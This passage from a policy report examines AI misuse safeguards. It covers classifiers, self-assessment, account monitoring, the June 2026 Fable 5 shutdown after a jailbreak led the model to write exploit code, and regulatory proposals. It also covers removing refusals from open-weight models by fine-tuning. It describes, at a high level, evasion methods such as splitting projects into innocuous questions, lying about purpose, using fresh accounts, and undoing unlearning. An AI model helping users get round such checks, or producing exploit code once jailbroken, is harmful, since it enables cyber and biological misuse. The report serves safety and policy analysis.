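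With Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Because Zhang and colleagues used another classifier as the standard, these figures leave out any misuse that both systems missed. A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. That is too many for blocking users, but may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine next.

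O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a jailbreak that has just worked on the model may also influence its judgement of the conversation. A separate classifier may have less context, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. The objection is sound in principle, but self-assessment does not always fail when the model has wrongly helped. It has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed since June. O'Shei expects providers to keep both kinds of check.

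Lying about the purpose of a request is a more general way to make several safeguards fail together. A convincing story about vaccine research might mislead the model, the classifiers and a human reviewer, since they all rely on the same text. Other information, such as the account's location or earlier requests, is more likely to expose the lie.

If a provider lets any one of its filters block a request, the system catches more misuse, but the false alarms add up. Two filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of requests could together wrongly block almost 1%. Requiring both filters to agree sharply reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous requests through. Anthropic's two-stage system is closer to this second arrangement because the second classifier only receives requests that the probe has flagged, so the probe has to be very sensitive for the system to work.

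### Monitoring accounts

A filter that checks each request separately does little to stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt to get past it had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the failed attempts leave a record, and a provider that reviews it may close the account before an attempt succeeds.

Providers can run slower and more powerful checks on stored conversations than on live ones. In 2025, Anthropic described a system in which fast classifiers blocked answers in real time and stronger ones searched for jailbreaks afterwards. The later checks can't take back an answer, but they can stop the user from getting another and help the company fix its filters.

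A flag can also start a human investigation. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier flagged a request to write a grant proposal for experiments that might make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The virus has no licensed treatment. Scientists also propose such research for legitimate reasons, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called cases like this "incredibly nuanced". Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution.

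Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance and fraud. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was an attempt to copy its abilities. This would be expected if Fable's stronger filters worked, but Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, and the report covers only selected cases that the company noticed.

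A user who can open another account can easily evade a ban. The users who hid their country while asking about pathogens had already got past regional blocks, and McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that they also disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic says companies that try to copy Claude's abilities use thousands of fake accounts. A ban still interrupts the work and forces the user to start again while avoiding detection, which is harder for an individual than for an organisation with a budget for new accounts.

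Safeguards also work only where a provider has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report. Contractors are less anonymous than the public, and the number of chats does not show that any were dangerous. But a classifier's published test results do not apply to conversations it never examined.

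### Projects split into harmless-looking questions

A person who wants to cause serious harm usually needs answers to many questions, most of which may be ordinary. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that someone can divide a larger project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A filter that checks each request separately may classify every one correctly and still miss the project.

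To recognise the project, the provider has to connect the requests. An exchange classifier can use earlier parts of the same conversation, and self-assessment covers the conversation as a whole. To find a pattern across several weeks, the provider needs stored records. If the user spreads the questions over several accounts, the provider first has to work out that the accounts belong to the same person. If the user spreads them over several companies, or takes the most suspicious ones to a model running on a private computer, no provider has all the requests.

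An attacker who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions faces difficulties too. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions, being unable to spot errors or fill in gaps. Each question gives the provider another chance to notice something suspicious, and some steps are hard to disguise. Dividing a project convincingly also requires understanding it fairly well, so this kind of evasion is more useful to trained scientists and professional hackers than to the novices whom most filters are meant to stop.

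Even a complete record of a user's messages may not show what the user intends. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The researchers who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A provider that could read every message in either project would still have to decide whether to believe the scientists, so it may also need to know who they are and where they work.

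### The cost to researchers and to privacy

Over-blocking mainly affects people who work in the fields the filters cover. The hand-over to a weaker model reduces the problem, and vetted researchers can apply for versions with fewer restrictions. But a scientist who can't get verified, or who needs an answer today, may turn to a model with weaker safeguards. If many do so, the filter makes legitimate work harder and leaves the provider with less information about how people use AI in dangerous fields.

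Users who know about a restriction can at least work around it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, however, it also announced safeguards against using the model to develop competing AI models. These would make the model less effective without telling the user (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but an affected AI researcher might wrongly blame a poor result on the model or the experiment. Secrecy makes a filter harder to evade because attackers can't tell when it has acted. It also prevents innocent users from reporting mistakes, so the provider is less likely to correct them.

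Monitoring raises a different problem, because providers store customers' data and many businesses handle medical, legal or financial records that they have promised not to share. Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule with Fable 5 and applied it even to traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it on time in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that safety monitoring had moved close to "potential government visibility", since authorities might seek access to what a provider stores.

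Anthropic changed its approach in September after customers complained. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs checks on customers' own infrastructure. By default, the customer does any human review instead of Anthropic. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that the system had entered public beta and could detect misuse spread across many requests.

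This arrangement gives businesses much of the privacy they asked for while still allowing the search for patterns. It works well against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, because the customer also wants to catch the culprit. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, perhaps behind a respectable company name, and reviews its own alarms. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic also let eligible businesses use Fable without any storage, so it could not search their past conversations for a divided project.

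## When a government orders a model withdrawn

Providers of hosted models choose their own filters, which a government may think are too weak. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after releasing them. Both models were back within three weeks, but people still disagree about who should be able to stop a release, and on what evidence.

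### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's filters. According to Anthropic, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico account that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

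The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

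The administration said it feared that hostile actors would get past the safeguards. It gave few details, but it had reason to worry. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Fable's full hacking ability, and one team had already found a way past them within days. Officials may not have known at first how much more the bypass could unlock.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tried the same tasks on less capable models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything.

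Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But outsiders had only its measurements to rely on, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons and had at first given the company only verbal evidence. The measurements are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker might have got from Fable.

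### The new classifier

In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming. The company says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

It is unclear how much the fix improved safety. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop others. Fable also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so some users may have received much the same help from the older model. The fix may still have been worthwhile if attackers could have developed the bypass into something more serious.

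Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already very good when the government objected to them, which makes the order harder to understand.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but did not say what standard other developers would have to meet.

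### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the dispute was over how serious the bypass was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

The last column of this table applies the criteria to Amazon's bypass, using what Anthropic disclosed about it.

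| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets abilities that existing tools and weaker models lack | Low, because weaker models did the same work |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low, with a few flaws found and one demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs little skill and few attempts to turn it into an attack | Uncertain, since the prompting seems to have been simple but the flaws were minor |
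| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to find | Low at first, but others might have found something similar |

The bypass looks minor on these scores, which is also Anthropic's view. The result depends mostly on capability gain, because even a simple, broad and well-known jailbreak does little damage if it only gives attackers what they can already get from another model.

Capability gain is also the criterion most open to dispute. Like other measures of marginal risk, it falls as competing models improve. The scale also rates the jailbreak already found, while a government may care more about whether it suggests that worse ones exist. For example, a narrow bypass found in an afternoon could be more worrying than a broader one that took experts months.

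The proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores or who should assign them. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple power grids or banks. That promise does not establish when a government should order a model withdrawn.

### Existing powers

Most government rules for advanced AI require developers to assess risks or report incidents, but few allow officials to stop a release.

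| Measure | What it involves | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The government can require a licence before foreigners get access | Yes, in effect |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Developers may offer models for early review | No |
| Testing by the US and UK institutes | Developers may offer models and safeguards for testing | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, in the EU |
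| California's frontier AI law | Developers must assess risks and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No |

President Trump signed the executive order ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests that cover hacking ability but not biology. Their developers can then volunteer for the early government review of up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose which partners get access next.

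Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, gives August 1 as the deadline for agencies to design this voluntary framework. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. That clause left the government's existing powers under other laws in place, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against Fable. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), points out that the order sets up a significant review system even though participation is voluntary. A developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's model also has a strong reason to volunteer.

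CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release when developers cooperate. The US government and the UK institute were among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, as part of thousands of hours of testing. The testing did not prevent the dispute, because testers cannot find every bypass and nobody had agreed in advance which findings should stop a release. After the shutdown, Anthropic voluntarily promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

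The European Union has the strongest written rules. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, developers that sign the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic has, must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before putting a model of this kind on the EU market, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, for example if they refuse to give it a model to evaluate. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine developers that do not comply.

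These rules mainly concern models that developers offer in the EU. CMS thought it was unclear whether they covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. An attacker outside Europe could also break into European systems with a model that its developer does not sell in Europe.

California requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model, and its maximum fine, which CMS gives as $1 million per violation, is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Such laws can give regulators and the public information they would otherwise lack, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

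### Whether export law fits

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the June order. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop American companies from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of its kind.

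The main advantage of export law is speed. The Commerce Department did not have to wait for Congress, and Anthropic complied within hours. A private letter can also protect sensitive information, such as details of an unfixed flaw.

Export law sorts users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access. The legal basis is also awkward, because Just Security ties this power to weapons of mass destruction, while the reported bypass concerned ordinary software flaws.

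Secrecy made it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus compared the company's announcements to describing its product as "a munition in every press release".

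Girnus also recalled that the US government had tried to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and such efforts had generally failed. The comparison only partly fits, because people could copy encryption software and pass it on, while Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the order did remove it. The order did not affect Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that could find the same flaws.

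Just Security concludes that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders. This is a good reason to write a law designed for the purpose, even if the government was right to worry about Fable.

### Proposals for a power to block releases

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, focuses on audits, risk assessments and incident reports. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

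In June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

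Safety advocates objected that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

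Amodei proposed much broader rules on November 30. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would have to test frontier models for risks involving biology, hacking and loss of control. Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block public releases, internal use and even training if a model poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a defined process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when to pause development. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most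 areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

Amodei argues for compulsory rules mainly because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. Voluntary testing cannot solve this, because the developer that most needs testing may refuse it. If the government could block internal use, it could also control models that a developer never releases.

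Opponents worry that a government may use this much power to punish a company it dislikes or to favour that company's rivals. A mistaken order can also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 in June, although they could presumably still use Mythos Preview. Amodei responds to the fear that China would catch up by proposing to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and better protection of model weights.

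Critics also distrust Anthropic's role in writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. The October draft somewhat supports the suspicion of self-interest, since it would have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. The November proposal is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would let the government stop even Anthropic's internal work.

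The burden of proof matters a great deal, and proposals assign it differently. Under the October draft, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, put the burden on developers in a post published the same day as Amodei's essay, writing that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

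The Fable case shows why neither rule is easy to apply. Commerce would probably have lost in court under the October draft, since it is hard to see how a bypass that weaker models could match created an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. But the same test might prevent officials from withdrawing a truly dangerous model until someone was about to cause harm with it. If developers had to prove that their safeguards were sufficient, the outcome would depend heavily on the standard of proof. Anthropic could not have shown that Fable was immune to jailbreaks, and no other developer could have shown this for its own model. A law could instead let officials suspend a model for a few days while they investigate, then require them to publish their reasons and persuade a court before extending the suspension. In June, that would have given the government time to compare Fable with weaker models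 without leaving customers to wait almost three weeks under a secret order.

Congress has been slow to act on any of this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats have promised to make AI a priority when they take control in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed and thought a veto-proof bipartisan majority was unlikely.

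## Whether safeguards can survive in downloadable weights

A government order can take a hosted model offline within hours, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Any safeguards in such a model must keep working on computers the developer doesn't control, where some users will try to remove them.

### What users can remove

A developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, but users can leave the classifier off. Refusal training is harder to avoid because it changes the weights, but leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people who work on policy, calls this kind of training "behavioral, not epistemic".

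Removing such safeguards is cheap and common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have modified thousands of text models to remove them. Most people who misuse these models don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because others share modified copies. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data may also weaken its refusals by accident.

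Researchers have therefore looked for more tamper-resistant protections. They usually measure tamper resistance by how much further training it takes to restore an ability. They count this training in tokens of text or in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of text. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can at most hope to make removing a safeguard so burdensome that few people will do it.

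### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, a user gains little by removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about biological threats. They measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions related to such threats.

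Their filter had two steps. A program first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". About 91% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A classifier then examined the rest to separate dangerous subjects from passing mentions. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage.

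The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that were not multiple-choice, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still knew much less about the subject than the ordinary model. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

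This is a big improvement, but the fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps could easily run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material, since the harmless dataset and tests used in the study cost over $200,000 to make.

That obstacle is smaller when the missing material is easy to find. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on such genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability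 the fine-tuning restored.

Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news article with one medical passage would lose only that passage. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

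An ordinary model would need only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model did. Filtering whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger. The filtered models were slightly worse at biology but not at other subjects. They could still learn to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to know a subject to recognise it.

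The 7,000-fold figure describes the model before anyone tampers with it. It does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing to restore the knowledge.

A developer may want several versions of a model, such as one with virology for vetted scientists and one without it for everyone else. Filtering makes this expensive because the developer has to train each version separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that confines what a model learns about a risky subject to a part of the weights that the developer can remove. A single training run produced versions whose abilities closely matched those of separately filtered models.

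A developer also can't prove that a filtered model is tamper-resistant by listing the data it left out, and has to test the model by trying to tamper with it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that a model may be able to use harmless data and general skills for the excluded task. Models can also differ in how fast they relearn. In one experiment, mathematically rearranging a model's weights slowed its relearning without removing any data or changing the model's answers.

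### Where filtering works less well

A filter removes facts but not the ability to read and reason, so a filtered model can still use a document someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when they could see the relevant summary.

O'Brien and colleagues think such a model would add little, because anyone who can find the right document could read it without AI. This is only partly convincing, since AI helped the novices in the computer-based study even though they all had internet access. But those models also had biological knowledge of their own. Casper and colleagues note that people without training in a subject are worse at searching for answers about it, and the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

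Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for computer security. Detailed knowledge about dangerous pathogens comes from a fairly small set of specialised texts, and a model without it can still be useful to most people. Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming. Finding a flaw requires understanding what code does and spotting where it could go wrong, which are the same skills good programmers use to fix bugs. A developer could leave out manuals on breaking into computers, but a strong programming model might work out many of the techniques without them, as Mythos Preview apparently did.

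A developer that removed enough code from the training data to prevent this would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its main customers, and for the defenders who repair software. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Filtering also seems to do little about general tendencies, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because these behaviors don't require precise knowledge.

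### Removing knowledge after training

Developers would spend much less by training one model on everything and removing the dangerous knowledge afterwards. Researchers call this removal unlearning. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that text on dangerous subjects produces meaningless internal activity, while text on other subjects produces roughly the same activity as before. Another method, circuit breaking, similarly disrupts the model's processing of harmful text.

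These methods do well until someone changes the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking was about as good as filtering at suppressing biological knowledge. It also helped stop models from using a document they were given, which filtering can't do. But the knowledge soon returned when the researchers fine-tuned the model on general encyclopedia articles with no particular connection to biology. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles.

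The two methods worked better together against several kinds of attack, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning when the model could also see a relevant document.

Rathi and Radford found that RMU, an unlearning method, failed after a thirteenth as much fine-tuning as their best filtered model. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. These methods probably hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little further training can restore it.

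### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers simulate tampering attacks during training and adjust the model's weights to make those attacks less effective. The best-known method of this kind is TAR. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it as a comparison, partly because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in other subjects.

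Inventors of such defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred. A defence may resist the attacks its inventors trained it against but fail against a slightly different one.

A newer approach begins much earlier. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the ordinary training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict medical articles as well as a model trained on everything.

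The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. The last column shows how much each defence increased error on biology questions, an unwanted side effect.

| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it (million tokens) | Increase in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 | 1.01 |
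| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression during training was about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone, though only three times as hard in the smallest models. It also did less damage to knowledge of biology than RMU or filtering tokens. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether the advantage will keep growing in larger models or apply to truly dangerous knowledge. 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, about as much as 15 to 20 novels. Every defence they tested failed within the range of fine-tuning they tried.

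Filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 300 million, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical articles by quickly picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of facts about a narrow subject, and their models were larger and had trained on far more text. The number of steps or tokens a model withstood therefore means little without the details of the test.

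*TamperBench* (2026) attempts to make such results comparable by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. Other researchers can use the same tools on new models. A shared set of attacks makes it harder for developers to test only against attacks their model survives, although real attackers may use methods outside the set.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

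In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The company assumed that some users would remove the safeguards, so it tried to find out how dangerous a capable misuser could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on dangerous requests to almost zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release these versions.

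Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The researchers also compared the biology version with open-weight models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

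The biology version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model did about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. On SecureBio's tests, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and three to five percentage points higher than DeepSeek's model.

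The hacking version barely improved on the original. It did worse than o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security, since it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising ideas. This fits the view that hacking depends largely on general skills, and later models are much better at these.

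OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do.

That conclusion was reasonable on the evidence, but the test had gaps. The researchers had limited training material, used fairly simple tools, and did not try to restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with other open-weight models was probably unfair to gpt-oss, because the researchers gave the extra training only to their own model.

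OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training set, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a lot from half the material. But it shows that a developer can say it has limited dangerous data without having made much difference.

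METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that the company had fully met five of the six most urgent. The exception was a request for clear criteria for deciding whether a model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them.

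METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. OpenAI only wanted suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. It also excluded attackers with more resources than the misuser it had imagined, and cases such as a biology company extensively retraining the model for its own work and then publishing the result.

Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. These tests could become standard if developers published the thresholds and described the imagined attacker in advance. Zhang proposes specifying the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time beforehand, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see the results. Outside testers could then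 repeat the work with a shared set of attacks such as *TamperBench*. Smaller developers might need a public institute to run the test, since few of them can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model.

A standard test should measure absolute danger as well as marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of small steps could take open-weight models past the High threshold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped write, recommends more cautious limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

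### Whether removable safeguards are worth having

One could conclude from this that safeguards in open-weight models are worthless. Someone determined to cause harm will download a modified copy, so the safeguards mostly get in the way of honest users. They may also give false reassurance. Developers often report how many dangerous requests their model refuses, but as Wallace and colleagues point out, this describes the released version, not what an attacker could turn it into.

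But many people who misuse models are less determined. A person who asks on impulse how to hurt someone will probably use whatever model is already installed, or someone else's app, and may give up after a refusal. Safeguards make a difference when people leave them in place, since the two models without safety training in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with nearly every request. Removing safeguards from the largest models also takes computing power and expertise that most people lack.

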